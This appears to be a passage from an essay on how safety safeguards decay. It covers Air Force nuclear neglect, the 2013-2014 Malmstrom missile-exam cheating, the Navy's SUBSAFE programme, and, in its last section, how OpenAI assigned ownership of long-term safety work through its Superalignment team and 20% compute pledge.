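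When the manager drops maintenance, output jumps to 400 units in the first week. It then falls, but stays above the previous 320 until the twelfth week, by which time the team has made about 470 more units than it would have with maintenance. That lead is gone by about week 24. Anyone judging the manager on six months' production would find nothing wrong, although the team now makes only about 6 units an hour instead of 10.

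If a new manager restores the 8 hours of maintenance at that point, weekly output immediately drops from about 246 units to about 197, so on the production chart they look worse than the manager who cut maintenance. Restoring the 8 hours only stops the decline, and recovering the lost capability would take more than 8 hours a week.

Repenning and Sterman wrote about factories and product development, where neglect eventually reduces output and somebody notices. Nuclear surety has no such signal, so the grace period lasts until there is an accident.

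Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a wing's chance of a serious custody failure is one in a thousand per year if crews do all the checks and one in a hundred if they skip them. A commander who stays two years and lets crews skip the checks has a 98% chance of avoiding such a failure, compared with 99.8% for one who insists on them.

If twenty such wings all skip the checks, there is about an 18% chance each year that at least one of them has a failure. Only someone responsible for all twenty, and for longer than one tour of duty, can expect to see a failure. This is a reason to give a safeguard an owner, separate from any concern about prestige.

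The evidence for the model comes from businesses, so how well it fits the Air Force is a matter of judgement. One episode that closely resembles it began in 2005, when the Air Force agreed to cut about 40,000 posts, largely to pay for new equipment, and made the cuts in a way that fell severely on the nuclear units. Repenning and Sterman also expect improvements to wear away faster where products and people change quickly, which is more true of an AI developer than of an air base.

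### Global Strike Command and the say-do gap

The inquiries disagreed about the remedy. In December 2007 the Defense Science Board decided against putting all the Air Force's nuclear forces under a single headquarters, fearing that such a large reorganisation would delay the fixes. It preferred to have B-52 squadrons take turns concentrating on nuclear duty, under the control of Strategic Command's Air Force component. It also wanted the main headquarters to have senior officers whose only daily business was the nuclear mission. Nine months later Schlesinger's panel argued that anything less than a single command under a four-star general would leave some of the root causes in place.

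The Air Force followed most of Schlesinger's advice. Global Strike Command took over both the bombers and the missiles, but it did not get a four-star commander because it seemed too small to justify one. In June 2014 the only four-star general directly responsible for the nuclear forces was the chief of staff, who also ran the whole Air Force. Air combat, space operations and airlift each had its own four-star general.

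The outside reviewers who reported to the Department of Defense that month found that the changes since 2007 had brought real improvements, but thought that attention had soon waned. They blamed the disappointing results on a "lack of clear ownership" at a level high enough to change the culture. Responsibility for the ten major activities they counted in the Air Force's nuclear work was scattered among at least twelve organisations. Support for the nuclear bombers alone involved at least four programme offices. The nuclear mission was Global Strike Command's main job, but others controlled much of what it needed to carry it out.

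This caused the say-do gap, which the crews saw in their daily work. Some launch control centres had equipment that stayed broken for months or years and repair orders at least five years old. Maintenance crews drove to remote missile sites with spare test sets, hoping one would work. Staffing charts showed units at 100%, but one unit, which the reviewers thought fairly typical, had 140% of its allotted apprentices and only 40% of its allotted qualified technicians and supervisors. The reviewers warned that more words without action would only deepen the doubts of people who had heard the promises before.

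The 2014 finding could also mean that ownership mattered less than the inquiries thought, because serious problems remained after the Air Force had carried out the main organisational remedy. The reviewers concluded that the remedy was incomplete. General Welch helped lead both this review and the one after Minot, so the two reviews' agreement is hardly independent. The broken equipment supports the reviewers' conclusion, since a commander who controlled the parts and the repair crews would have had little excuse for it. It is less clear that a four-star commander would have made missile officers want to go on alert. The Navy's steadier record with its submarines, under much longer-lived organisations, is probably better evidence that ownership matters than anything the Air Force did after 2007.

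### Fixing faults or promoting the weapons

Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists, a group that follows nuclear arsenals closely, complained that Schlesinger's panel had slid into advocacy in its second report, which covered the Department of Defense as a whole. He accepted that many of the report's recommendations were reasonable. But the panel had also taken positions that would not have stopped a crew from loading the wrong missiles. It called for the department to extend the life of a nuclear cruise missile carried by the Navy or develop a successor. It also defended keeping nuclear bombs in Europe, although the American command there thought long-range forces could deter an attack just as credibly.

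Kristensen also had a different explanation for the decline. In his view, nuclear weapons were no longer central to American security, and the Air Force's nuclear skills had faded as a result. He thought the country should respond by reconsidering which parts of the nuclear mission it still needed.

Much of the evidence holds despite this objection. The 24 offices, the ranks of the people who worked on nuclear forces full time, the closed depot and the unanswered warnings are documented, and they are as worrying to someone who wants fewer warheads as to someone who wants more. Kristensen's explanation is compatible with that worry, because a mission can lose its safeguards even when it shrinks for good reasons. Retiring weapons would leave fewer to guard, but the checks on the rest would matter as much as before.

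The findings about prestige are less certain. Schlesinger's panel wanted airmen to believe again that their mission was vital. If Kristensen was right that the mission mattered less than it once had, some of the low morale reflected an accurate view of it, and telling airmen otherwise was likely to widen the gap between what leaders said and what they did. The promotion figures and the missile officers' eagerness to leave alert duty still point to real problems. But the Air Force could have rewarded people for guarding and counting warheads well without making a case for more warheads.

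The Defense Science Board's way of counting ranks works for any safeguard, including those a safety team at an AI developer looks after. It means asking who works only on that safeguard, and at what rank. For the headquarters of Strategic Command in 2007, the answer was a lieutenant colonel or the naval equivalent. Global Strike Command's experience suggests also asking whether that person can get a broken test set replaced without going to another general.

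## Malmstrom, 2013-2014: perfect scores and cheating

Nothing happens on a normal alert, so a missile crew's work seldom shows which officers are good and which are average. Commanders at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana used exam scores to compare their officers, and dozens of officers shared answers to get perfect scores.

### The monthly tests

Each month a missile officer took three written tests of about 30 questions and then a session in a launch simulator. The pass mark was 90%, so an officer could miss three questions out of 30 and still pass. Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, the head of Global Strike Command, described the tests at a March 2014 briefing, transcribed in *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (Department of Defense, 2014). At the same briefing, Deborah Lee James, the civilian head of the Air Force, said that officers had felt driven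 to score 100%, and that in some cases the scores alone had decided who got promoted.

According to *Organizational Dysfunction in the US Air Force* (Fujii-Takamoto 2016), an Air Force officer's thesis that quotes the investigators' report at length, the monthly training and tests were only supposed to keep skills fresh between the separate evaluations that qualified each officer for twelve months. But leaders and crews came to treat them as a monthly renewal of the qualification, so a mistake made while learning counted against the learner. Officers concluded that looking for their own errors and admitting to them did them no good.

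The scores mattered because commanders had little else to judge officers by. A successful alert left no visible result beyond completed checklists and working equipment. Supervisors could compare officers only by their mistakes, and tests produced mistakes they could count. Commanders also used high averages to show their own superiors that the unit was ready for inspection. An officer who scored below 100% could lose the chance to become an instructor, which was the usual way to spend fewer nights underground.

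### What the investigators found

Four officers were at the centre of the cheating. They sent answers to other officers by text message, sometimes as photographs, and one message included a classified answer. Investigators first thought the cheating had happened in August and September 2013, but the officers' phones showed possible cheating from November 2011 to November 2013. According to Newstalk KGVO's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*, the investigators thought it might never have been discovered without the drugs inquiry that led agents to the phones.

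The published numbers differ because the inquiry kept growing and because officials counted different groups. Garamone's *34 ICBM launch officers implicated in cheating probe* reported the first figure, 34, on the day the Air Force announced the scandal. Within weeks it had risen to 92. The later figures fit together as follows, though the 82 was calculated by subtraction and the Air Force did not publish it.

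| | Investigators' report, 26 February 2014 | Briefing, 27 March 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Officers implicated | 98 | 100 |
| Cases kept by criminal investigators | 10 | 9 |
| Cases passed to commanders | 88 | 91 |
| Of those, allegation not substantiated | 9 | 9 |
| Remaining for commanders to discipline | 79 | 82 |

By March, investigators had cleared nine of the 100 officers. Criminal investigators still had the cases of a different group of nine, eight for mishandling classified information and three for suspected drug use (some for both). Subtracting either group from 100 leaves 91, so some accounts give 91 as the number of cheats and others give it as the number of cases that commanders handled.

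Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* sorted the 79 officers by what they had done. Twenty-eight had both sent and received answers, and four had only sent them. Thirty had received test information, nine had asked for answers and got them, and three had asked without success. Five knew about the cheating and did not report it. In all, 67 of the 79 had received some help. The breakdown does not show how often, and Wilson said some had cheated only once. Malmstrom had roughly 200 missile officers, and the inquiry implicated about half of them.

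Many officers may not have thought of it as cheating at first. On alert, they worked in pairs and were supposed to catch each other's mistakes, but they took the tests alone. An experienced crew commander who gave a new deputy an answer was doing something close to what the job required. Some instructors at the initial training course in California had led students to expect help with tests, and pressure to score 100%, once they reached their bases. The Washington Examiner's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership* reports that investigators found leaders had pressured young officers while "tacitly condoning" help for those who might fall short. The investigators found no evidence that commanders knew about the text messages.

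### Passing was easy and perfection was not

Soon after the announcement, the Air Force made the rest of the missile force retake the exam. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam* reported that 472 officers took it and 21 failed, a pass rate of 95.6%, which the Pentagon's spokesman called in line with historical averages. Wilson said that none of the officers who cheated had needed the answers to pass.

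The retest supports him only indirectly, because the officers under investigation did not take it. It does show that nearly all the officers who had nothing to do with the cheating could pass while under intense scrutiny.

It also suggests how unlikely a perfect record was. Suppose the retest had 30 questions, like each monthly test, and every officer had the same chance of getting each question right. A 95.5% chance per question would then produce a pass rate of about 95.6%. But such an officer would get all 30 questions right about one time in four, and all 90 of a month's questions right less than one time in fifty. Officers differ in ability, so these figures are only a rough guide.

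Better officers would have had trouble too. Someone who answers 99% of questions correctly has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of getting 100 in a row right. The same officer would fail a 30-question test only about once in 4,500 attempts. Over a year of monthly tests, or about 1,080 questions, the chance of a perfect record is about one in 50,000. An officer would need to know 99.94% of the answers to have an even chance of a perfect year. Study packs and practice tests would have raised the officers' odds, but a commander who expected 100% every month was still asking for something that honest work could rarely produce.

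### Why the scores stopped working

In the 1970s, the economist Charles Goodhart observed in a discussion of monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government tries to use it for control. People now call this Goodhart's law and usually shorten it to "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure." A high score at Malmstrom would once have been decent evidence that an officer had studied, but after scores began to decide careers, it could also mean that a friend had sent the officer the answers by phone.

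An example with invented numbers shows how badly this can mislead a commander. Suppose a unit has 100 officers. Fifty are honest and answer 99% of questions correctly, and the other 50 cheat and always score 100%. After one month, about 20 of the honest officers and all 50 cheats have perfect records. After six months, probably no honest officer has a perfect record, while all 50 cheats still do. A commander who promotes officers with perfect records would then be promoting almost only cheats.

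The tests also got harder. Outside reviewers who reported to the Department of Defense in June 2014 found that when officials thought the results were too good, they made the questions more difficult and more finely worded, which required more memorising. The Navy's reactor operators, some of whom had also cheated, complained of the same thing. Cheating probably made this worse. Shared answers raised the average score, which would have prompted harder questions and given officers more reason to cheat.

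Honest officers can also respond badly to a measure. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Suppose a missile officer can spend spare hours either memorising test questions or practising how to handle a fault with a crew partner, and finds an hour of either equally tiring. Under the model, the officer will divide the time between them only if an extra hour earns the same reward in each. If memorising earns any reward, however small, and practice earns none, the officer will spend every spare hour memorising.

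Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer who needs both tasks done but can measure only one may do better not to reward the measured one. This works if people will do a reasonable amount of both without a reward. The missile officers probably would have, since the 2014 reviewers found them proud of their work and convinced that it mattered.

The argument would be weaker if memorising the questions had also taught officers to handle real faults, because rewarding high scores would then have done some good. The evidence suggests that it taught them little. Crews told the investigators that the tests were a poor measure of how well they did the job, and Wilson said leaders had forgotten that work in the field mattered more than work in the classroom. Officers who have just been through a cheating scandal have reason to criticise the exam, but the reviewers heard similar complaints from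 sailors on other programmes.

### Four bad officers or a bad system

Wilson also offered a simpler explanation: the cheating would probably never have happened if the Air Force had removed the four officers at the centre of it. Reporters pointed out that this was hard to reconcile with his account of a culture problem across the whole missile force. One told him that talk of perfectionism sounded like an excuse.

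The simpler explanation has some support. About half of Malmstrom's missile officers faced the same pressure and, as far as anyone knows, did not cheat. The other two missile bases had the same kind of tests, and the investigators found no cheating there. When they surveyed all three bases, Malmstrom's crews had less confidence in the fairness and integrity of their tests, by a margin too large to be chance. But the survey came after the scandal broke, which may have made Malmstrom's crews more willing to say so.

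The Air Force searched much less thoroughly for cheating at the other two bases. Agents had examined phones at Malmstrom, but elsewhere the Air Force held group discussions and asked each crew member to report any cheating they knew of, so an officer who had cheated would have had to volunteer it. Fujii-Takamoto notes that crews at those bases had similar attitudes towards the tests. The scoring system probably made cheating attractive at all three bases, while four officers with phones made it easy at Malmstrom.

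The Air Force removed nine of the wing's leaders, and the wing's commander resigned. None of them had taken part in the cheating, but Wilson said they should have known about it. The investigators also faulted leaders much higher in the chain of command, whom the Air Force did not punish.

### From too few inspections to too many

The demand for perfect scores was part of a wider reaction to the Minot flight and the Taiwan shipment. The Air Force's nuclear inspections had been thin and predictable before 2008, but it then held many more of them. In 2013 the missile wing at Minot went through 32 inspections, exercises and similar events, including its own rehearsals for outside visits. These took up more than 100 days of the year and 293 working days of time from squadron commanders and more senior officers. The wing also received 59 other visits, including one by a French delegation.

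A routine surety inspection of a base in the United States could bring 90 inspectors from three organisations. In Europe it could bring 150, and some small units there had more people inspecting a given job than doing it. The 2014 reviewers called the result a culture in which "inspection is the mission". Some units described their daily work to the reviewers in terms of what inspectors would look at.

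One person's mistake could make a whole wing fail its inspection. The Department of Defense's summary of its internal review says this problem was worse in the Air Force partly because a missile wing inspection covers about 4,000 people, while a submarine inspection covers 180. As an illustration, if each person had a one-in-a-thousand chance of making an error serious enough to fail the unit, a submarine would have no such errors about 84% of the time, and a missile wing about 2% of the time. Inspectors do not watch all 4,000 people, so the real difference is smaller, but a wing commander could reasonably fear that someone would make a serious error.

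The reviewers described leaders who demanded zero mistakes even in minor paperwork, mainly to avoid outside criticism, and wrote that "micro-perfection generates macro-risk to the mission." They said leaders also responded to each failure with a new procedure meant to prevent it from ever happening again. Many headquarters issued these procedures, and only the wing had to follow all of them, but its commander could not comply with them all.

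Their clearest example was the programme for checking that people who handle nuclear weapons are fit and reliable. It was supposed to help commanders notice staff in trouble, such as those with debts or a failing marriage, but by 2014 it had become largely an audit of medical records. A sprained ankle or an eye appointment could suspend someone from nuclear duty, so some of the most conscientious people skipped medical appointments to avoid letting their team down. Others who wanted to escape a dull duty could say they were stressed. As a result, the programme was losing information about the people it monitored, even though its records looked better.

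The Department of Defense had already dropped most of the extra paperwork from its own rules, but the reviewers found no commander who had stopped demanding it. Most commanders admitted they kept it as protection against inspectors.

The reviewers relied largely on people who faced many inspections, and such people naturally dislike them, but the counts of days and inspectors do not depend on their opinions. The complaints also do not mean that the Air Force was wrong to inspect more after Minot, where crews had stopped checking missiles and nobody had noticed. The problem was that the new inspections rewarded good paperwork. An inspector who searches years of records for one missing entry learns little about whether a crew looks inside a missile, but gives a frightened crew good reason to perfect its records.

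### Two good reports in 2013

Outside experts did not foresee the trouble. A Defense Science Board task force, again led by General Larry Welch, visited the nuclear forces from August to December 2012, when officers at Malmstrom had probably been sharing answers for about a year. Its *Final Report of the Permanent Task Force on Nuclear Weapons Surety*, published in April 2013, described the forces as "thoroughly professional, disciplined, committed to the mission" and found that morale had improved since 2010.

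Alongside its praise, the task force warned that intense inspection since 2007 had affected how people worked, and that decisions to avoid very small technical risks were creating much larger ones. But Burns (2014), in *Cheating nuclear force described as 'thoroughly professional' in 2013*, reported that the Air Force's chief of staff, General Mark Welsh, was reassured by the findings. Welsh wrote to other generals that nothing in them suggested "a larger, hidden problem". The same month, the Air Force suspended 19 launch officers at Minot. Welsh's spokeswoman later said he had read the report as dealing mainly with organisation, not with people's attitudes.

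Malmstrom's own inspection results went from bad to perfect that year. *Malmstrom Air Force Security Failed Nuke Test* (Flathead Beacon, 2014) reports that the base failed a surety inspection in August because a security team could not quickly retake a missile silo from mock attackers, and that an internal review called this a "critical deficiency". The 2014 reviewers thought such exercises were often unrealistic, because the attackers knew everything about the site and each weakness led to a permanent new requirement, but this one had still revealed a specific task that the wing could not do.

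In October inspectors returned for a narrower inspection and found "zero errors or deficiencies", as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The improvement in security may well have been real, since the Air Force had sent a specialist to run Malmstrom's security forces from August to November. But the phone evidence suggests that the cheating may have been going on that same month. The inspectors were not looking for cheating, so their perfect result was no evidence that the exam scores the Air Force used to choose its leaders were reliable.

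### Pass or fail

In March 2014 Wilson announced that the Air Force would keep the 90% pass mark but record only whether an officer had passed. He also planned to make missile officers' evaluations more like those of aircrews. Every 17 months an officer would take one written test with reference books and one without, deal with emergencies in the simulator, and then go on alert while an evaluator watched. Missile officers would also have to memorise a short list of emergency steps, as aircrews already did. The Air Force drew on three studies for these changes, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists notes that the studies largely reached the same conclusions.

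Holmström and Milgrom's argument supports both parts of the plan. Pass-fail records weaken the reward for the task that was easy to measure, and watching crews at work makes the neglected task easier to see. Evaluators can't see everything, because nobody can launch a missile for practice. Wilson answered that crews make plenty of decisions in ordinary maintenance and security, and that the simulator covers the rest.

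Pass-fail records take the pressure off strong officers but not necessarily off weaker ones. An officer who answers 95.5% of questions correctly would fail about one test in 23, or between one and two a year at three tests a month. The officer has little reason to cheat if a failure leads to retraining, but as much reason as before if it ends a career. The 2014 reviewers accordingly recommended that leaders normally correct errors instead of punishing them.

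There is little public evidence of how well the repairs worked. The reviewers visited within months of the announcement, too early to judge, though they called a recent overhaul of Air Force inspections "unquestionably positive". They noted that it did not yet cover surety inspections, where they thought it would help most. Fujii-Takamoto, writing in 2016, worried that improvements stalled with every change in the Air Force's leadership. The reliability programme is another reason for caution, because its rules had changed but commanders had carried on as before. A commander who still wants to rank officers can keep an unofficial list of who has failed a test, or rank them by their field evaluations instead. Wilson said that the simulator sessions, meant for training, had turned into evaluations.

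The Air Force could have doubted the scores without searching any phones. If officers who answer a thousand questions a year regularly get every one right, either the questions are too easy to show who knows the job or people are sharing answers. A manager at an AI developer, or anywhere else, should be suspicious of safety results that are always perfect, especially if careers depend on them.

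## The Navy's programmes: safety practices that lasted

The Air Force's history alone cannot show which change did the damage, because the Soviet Union collapsed, budgets fell, and the command that had run the bombers closed at about the same time. The Navy went through much of the same upheaval and cut its nuclear forces in the same years, under the same Department of Defense, but its missile submarine force kept up its standards much better.

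### One organisation for one missile

In 1991 the President ordered nuclear weapons off the Navy's aircraft carriers and other surface ships. That eventually left the Navy with one type of deployed nuclear weapon, the Trident missile, which it carries on submarines. An organisation called Strategic Systems Programs buys and maintains these missiles, and stores and guards them at two shore bases. Its director, an admiral, reports to the head of the Navy.

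In 2007 the Defense Science Board found the Navy's Strategic Systems Programs "virtually unchanged" since the Cold War, while the Air Force had spread the same kind of work among several organisations. The board wanted the Air Force to set up a single technical organisation like the Navy's, led by a two-star general and responsible only for nuclear systems.

A year later the Secretary of Defense Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons Management, Schlesinger's panel, also found that the Navy had kept its commitment to the mission. Crews in both services believed that the country's leaders had lost interest in them. The panel summed up the Navy's attitude as "We know that the President and Secretary of Defense don't care—but we do." One submarine crew had told General Welch that they stayed motivated because their captain and the commanders above him cared. These are impressions from visits, not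 survey results, but they suggest that commanders close to the work can make up for indifference at the top.

The Navy's inspection record looks excellent but is weaker evidence than it seems. Between 1992 and 2008 its submarines and their shore bases passed 325 of 335 nuclear inspections, or 97%. The Air Force's results had looked good too. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which checks the services' nuclear inspections, had inspected units alongside the two services 110 times in ten years and had disagreed with a service's overall rating only once. After the Minot flight it watched Air Force inspectors in 13 units and disagreed with the results of five. The agency had watched Navy inspectors only three times since 2004. It agreed with them each time, but three visits are too few to show much.

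Better evidence comes from Admiral Donald, who investigated the Taiwan shipment and then reviewed the Navy's own nuclear work in August 2008. He judged it satisfactory overall but listed ten areas that needed significant improvement. Donald ran the Navy's reactor programme, so he was not an outsider, but he would probably have listed fewer problems if he had been protecting his service.

### Where the Navy neglected its nuclear work

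One senior leader told Schlesinger's panel that the Navy's nuclear work was "fraying at the edges". Much of the decline was in work that Strategic Systems Programs did not control.

The clearest case was the nuclear version of the Tomahawk cruise missile. Strategic Systems Programs stored it, but the office that managed the Navy's ordinary cruise missiles ran the programme. Secretaries of Defense had repeatedly told the Navy to maintain the missile until it had a successor, but the Navy had not done what this required. Donald found serious funding and management problems that the office had missed in its self-assessment. The Navy may have neglected the missile because it saw little use for it, a view some outside critics shared. If so, it let the weapon decay without getting permission to retire it.

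In the mid-1990s, the Department of Defense moved the job of checking contractors from Strategic Systems Programs to a general contracts agency with little nuclear experience. Donald found that the agency lacked inspection plans, kept poor records of tests and had complacent inspectors.

Navy headquarters had declined much as Air Force headquarters had. In 1990 the most senior person there working mainly on nuclear matters was a one-star admiral, and by 2007 it was a civil servant roughly equal in rank to a captain. The Navy responded to Donald's review by setting up two senior councils to oversee its nuclear work and making one admiral responsible for staff action on it.

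These cases are useful because they come from the same service, with the same traditions and budget pressures. The Navy looked after the work that had a strong owner and neglected some of the work without one.

But ownership did not protect everything. Strategic Systems Programs took on several new jobs without extra civilian staff. At Kings Bay in Georgia, the Navy cut the number of instructors and staff who trained missile submarine crews from about 340 to 150 in four years. Inspections showed no immediate loss of performance, but the submarine commanders all worried that the school was near a tipping point. The school may have been in the grace period that Repenning and Sterman describe, before the damage shows.

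### The loss of USS Thresher

The Navy's best-known safety programme protects submarines from sinking. On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that the Navy believed a pipe joint had probably failed and flooded the engine room. In this account, salt water short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew tried to surface by blowing water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air system probably froze and blocked the pipes.

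Thresher had about 3,000 brazed joints exposed to sea pressure. At its last shipyard visit, workers tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, but only as far as they could without delaying the submarine. About 14% were substandard, which implied more than 400 bad joints in the whole vessel. The shipyard therefore had evidence of a serious fault before Thresher sailed.

Bryant (2018), in *Declassify the Thresher Data*, disputes the Navy's account and argues that burst piping was probably not the underlying cause. Volunteers who studied 1,700 pages of released testimony link the apparent cause to an increase in the submarine's operating depth, in an analysis published with the U.S. Naval Institute. The dispute matters less than it might because the Navy set out to fix all the deficiencies the inquiries had found in specifications, construction, maintenance and operating procedures, rather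 than one faulty part.

### How SUBSAFE works

Less than two months after the accident, the Navy created the Submarine Safety Program, known as SUBSAFE. Its only purpose is to give "maximum reasonable assurance" that a submarine will keep water out and can get back to the surface if it floods. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. For each submarine, the Navy keeps books showing which structures and parts fall within SUBSAFE, so a worker can check whether a job is covered.

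Every covered part needs what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, such as a weld record, a pressure test result or a signed assembly form. The Navy will not certify a part without it, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done", in Sullivan's words. The Navy keeps these records for the life of the submarine. If a repair crew later opens a certified system, the people who authorise, carry out and test the work must each sign for it. The Air Force had dropped a similar signature for its bomber weapons before the Minot flight.

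Records can be false, so the Navy also carries out audits. Before a new or overhauled submarine goes to sea, auditors check a sample of its records and inspect some of the installed equipment. Other audits examine how an organisation works, partly by watching jobs in progress. These cover shipyards, contractors, the fleet, and the headquarters that runs SUBSAFE.

The Navy divides authority among three offices. Programme managers are responsible for cost and schedule. A separate technical authority writes the requirements and decides whether to allow exceptions, and a safety office manages SUBSAFE and runs the audits. When a programme manager asks for a submarine's certification, representatives of the other two offices must be present and agree, and any of the three can stop the process until the problem is resolved. Under these rules, a manager in a hurry could not have decided alone to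 leave most of Thresher's joints untested.

The three offices are only partly independent. They belong to the same Navy command, and the admiral in charge of submarine programmes makes the final decision on a new submarine but also has reason to want it delivered on time. The protection comes from giving the power to say no to people who are not responsible for the schedule.

Staff must also attend training about Thresher every year. They watch a video and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, and the trainers remind them that people were dying as it happened. Few staff will ever see an accident that their work could have prevented, so the recording partly substitutes for that experience.

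### The loss record

Between 1915 and 1963 the US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or one every three years. At that rate, it would have lost about 13 more by 2003. It lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard and had not been certified under the SUBSAFE programme. According to NAVSEA, the command that runs the programme, the Navy has lost none since.

SUBSAFE does not account for the whole improvement. Submarines built in 1915 were far more dangerous than nuclear ones for reasons unrelated to paperwork, and crews, rescue methods and navigation also changed. Sullivan said that SUBSAFE would probably not have saved Scorpion, but NAVSEA describes the cause of the loss as unknown, so nobody can be sure what would have prevented it. Still, no certified submarine has sunk in decades of deep diving. That is a better test than nuclear weapons storage offers, because water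 pressure acts on every hull on every dive.

SUBSAFE also began to decay. By 1984 it had gone more than twenty years without losing a certified submarine, and the Navy ordered a full evaluation to see whether people were still following the rules. In 1985 the Navy made the safety office independent, and the office's audits turned up discrepancies. A group of senior engineers then visited submarine facilities, and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 made their work more urgent. They found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success", with people treating requirements as goals.

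Bomber crews at Minot had drifted in much the same way, but the Air Force learned of it only when a bomber flew with nuclear weapons by mistake. The Navy looked for drift and found it before losing another submarine. SUBSAFE's rules did not keep people careful for twenty years, so the programme has probably lasted as much because of these checks on it as because of its original design.

### What the Columbia board recommended

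NASA, the US space agency, was already studying SUBSAFE when it lost a second shuttle. NASA and the Navy began comparing methods in August 2002, and 40 people from Sullivan's command spent the week of 13 January 2003 at Kennedy Space Center in Florida. The shuttle Columbia took off from there on 16 January and broke up on its return on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

In its August 2003 report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board presented SUBSAFE, the Navy's reactor programme and a non-profit company that checks military space launches as models for NASA. At NASA, the managers responsible for the shuttle's cost and schedule also controlled its technical requirements and could waive them, and the safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for funding. The board recommended an independent technical authority that would control the technical requirements and decide on every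 waiver.

The board chose its models because they had succeeded. It did not look for failed organisations with the same features, so its comparison cannot establish which features matter. The accidents are stronger evidence for separating technical decisions from schedule, since schedule had also limited the testing of Thresher's joints.

### How far the two services can be compared

Missile submarines have a simpler job than the Air Force's nuclear units. A submarine on patrol has one central mission, but a B-52 can also fly in conventional wars, and commanders wanted to use it for them. The Navy also had fewer kinds of nuclear equipment to look after, and the number hardly changed, from eight types of submarine, missile and warhead in 1990 to seven in 2007. The Air Force still had 13 types after its cuts.

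Air Force and Navy inspection results are hard to compare because a missile wing inspection covers about 22 times as many people as a submarine inspection. Suppose each submarine-sized group of airmen had the same 97% chance of passing as the Navy's units, and the whole wing failed if any one group did. The wing would pass only about half the time (0.97^22 is 0.51). The real effect is smaller, but a wing could do equally good work and still have a much worse record.

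Submariners also have a personal reason to care about safety, because a flooded submarine kills the people who skipped the checks along with everyone else. Many of the designers and managers go to sea on the submarine's trials, so they share the risk. This helps to explain SUBSAFE's success, and it suggests that the same rules may work less well where a failure would not harm the people doing the checks. Strategic Systems Programs is closer to the Air Force's situation, because a mistake with a stored warhead may never harm the person who made it.

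The outside reviewers who reported to the Department of Defense in 2014 gave further reasons for the submariners' better morale. Few public critics questioned the need for missile submarines, the Navy was planning to replace them with new ones, and officers could build a career by moving between missile and attack submarines. Air Force missile officers had none of these advantages.

Some of the difference was nevertheless a choice. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the Navy also sent people overseas from its submarine bases, which reduced staff at the shore installations by about 10%. But it exempted the missile submarines' crews and the guards at the weapons stores. The Air Force could have protected its nuclear units in the same way.

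The reviewers thought the Navy's arrangement worked but depended too much on the personalities and backgrounds of the people in charge. By 2014 the head of Strategic Systems Programs was a three-star admiral with a long tenure, as Schlesinger's panel had recommended. Long tenures mean fewer handovers at which knowledge can be lost, but a poor director could do years of damage, and few people below the director would have the standing to object.

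### Cheating at Charleston

The Navy had its own exam scandal, which came to light in early 2014, soon after Malmstrom's. It happened at Charleston, South Carolina, where sailors learn to run a nuclear reactor by operating one ashore. Their instructors are also sailors, and many seek the posting because they can earn an advanced qualification there that they need for promotion to chief petty officer. Some sailors cheated on an exam for this qualification.

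The reviewers thought the pressures were similar to those on missile officers. Sailors had moved their families to Charleston, and some had bought houses, believing that their careers depended on passing. They routinely worked 12-hour days and studied afterwards.

Naval Reactors, the office responsible for the Navy's reactors and for training their operators, was as clear an owner as any in the US military. Its four-star director serves for eight years, and the Columbia board had held it up as a model for NASA. But Naval Reactors had added to the pressure by letting each instructor take twice as many students. It did so because the training reactors were old and often out of service, which left students waiting up to a year for a place. None of the instructors who met the reviewers thought the change was a good idea.

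Elsewhere in the reactor force, sailors said that examiners adjusted the monthly tests to produce a chosen average and failure rate, because outside inspectors might call a test too easy if most people passed. If examiners do this, their superiors can't tell from the average score whether sailors know more than they did last year.

The Air Force's investigators had asked how leaders and the testing culture contributed to the cheating at Malmstrom. The Navy's investigation of Charleston focused on the accused sailors and did not examine whether their organisation was partly to blame. Naval Reactors had taken up that question itself, and the reviewers asked the Navy's leaders to make sure the director of Naval Reactors reported on it in depth.

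## Who is responsible for safety at OpenAI: teams and posts, 2023-2026

In the Navy, the nuclear work that held up best had an owner who stayed for years. Since 2023, OpenAI has tried several times to give its long-term safety work an owner, assigning senior leaders, promising a large amount of computing power and creating a very well-paid post. None of these arrangements has survived in its original form. Two questions from the Air Force's history help in judging them: whether a senior person works only on long-term safety, and whether that work leads to promotion.

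### Superalignment and the promised 20%

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, which would work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, who ran the company's work on alignment, the effort to make models pursue the aims their developers intend. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company meant to solve the problem within four years and would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the effort. Researchers need computing time to test ideas on large models, and every team wants more of it, so this promise mattered as much as a budget would elsewhere.

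Leike worked on this problem full time, and Sutskever could represent the team among the company's leaders. Together they came close to what the Air Force inquiries meant by an owner.

The promise was hard to check, though. OpenAI dedicated the computing power to the problem and, while it called the new team its main research bet, it expected many other teams to contribute, so it could count computing power they used toward the 20%. The 20% was also a share of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more chips.

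Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in the first year and that its supply tripled every year after that. Over four years it would use 100 + 300 + 900 + 2,700, or 4,000 units. If the promise meant a fifth of the first year's supply, spread over the four years, safety would get 20 units, or 0.5% of the total. If it meant a fifth of the first year's supply every year, safety would get 80 units, or 2%. On either reading, OpenAI could have kept its promise while giving safety no more than 2% of its computing power over the four years.

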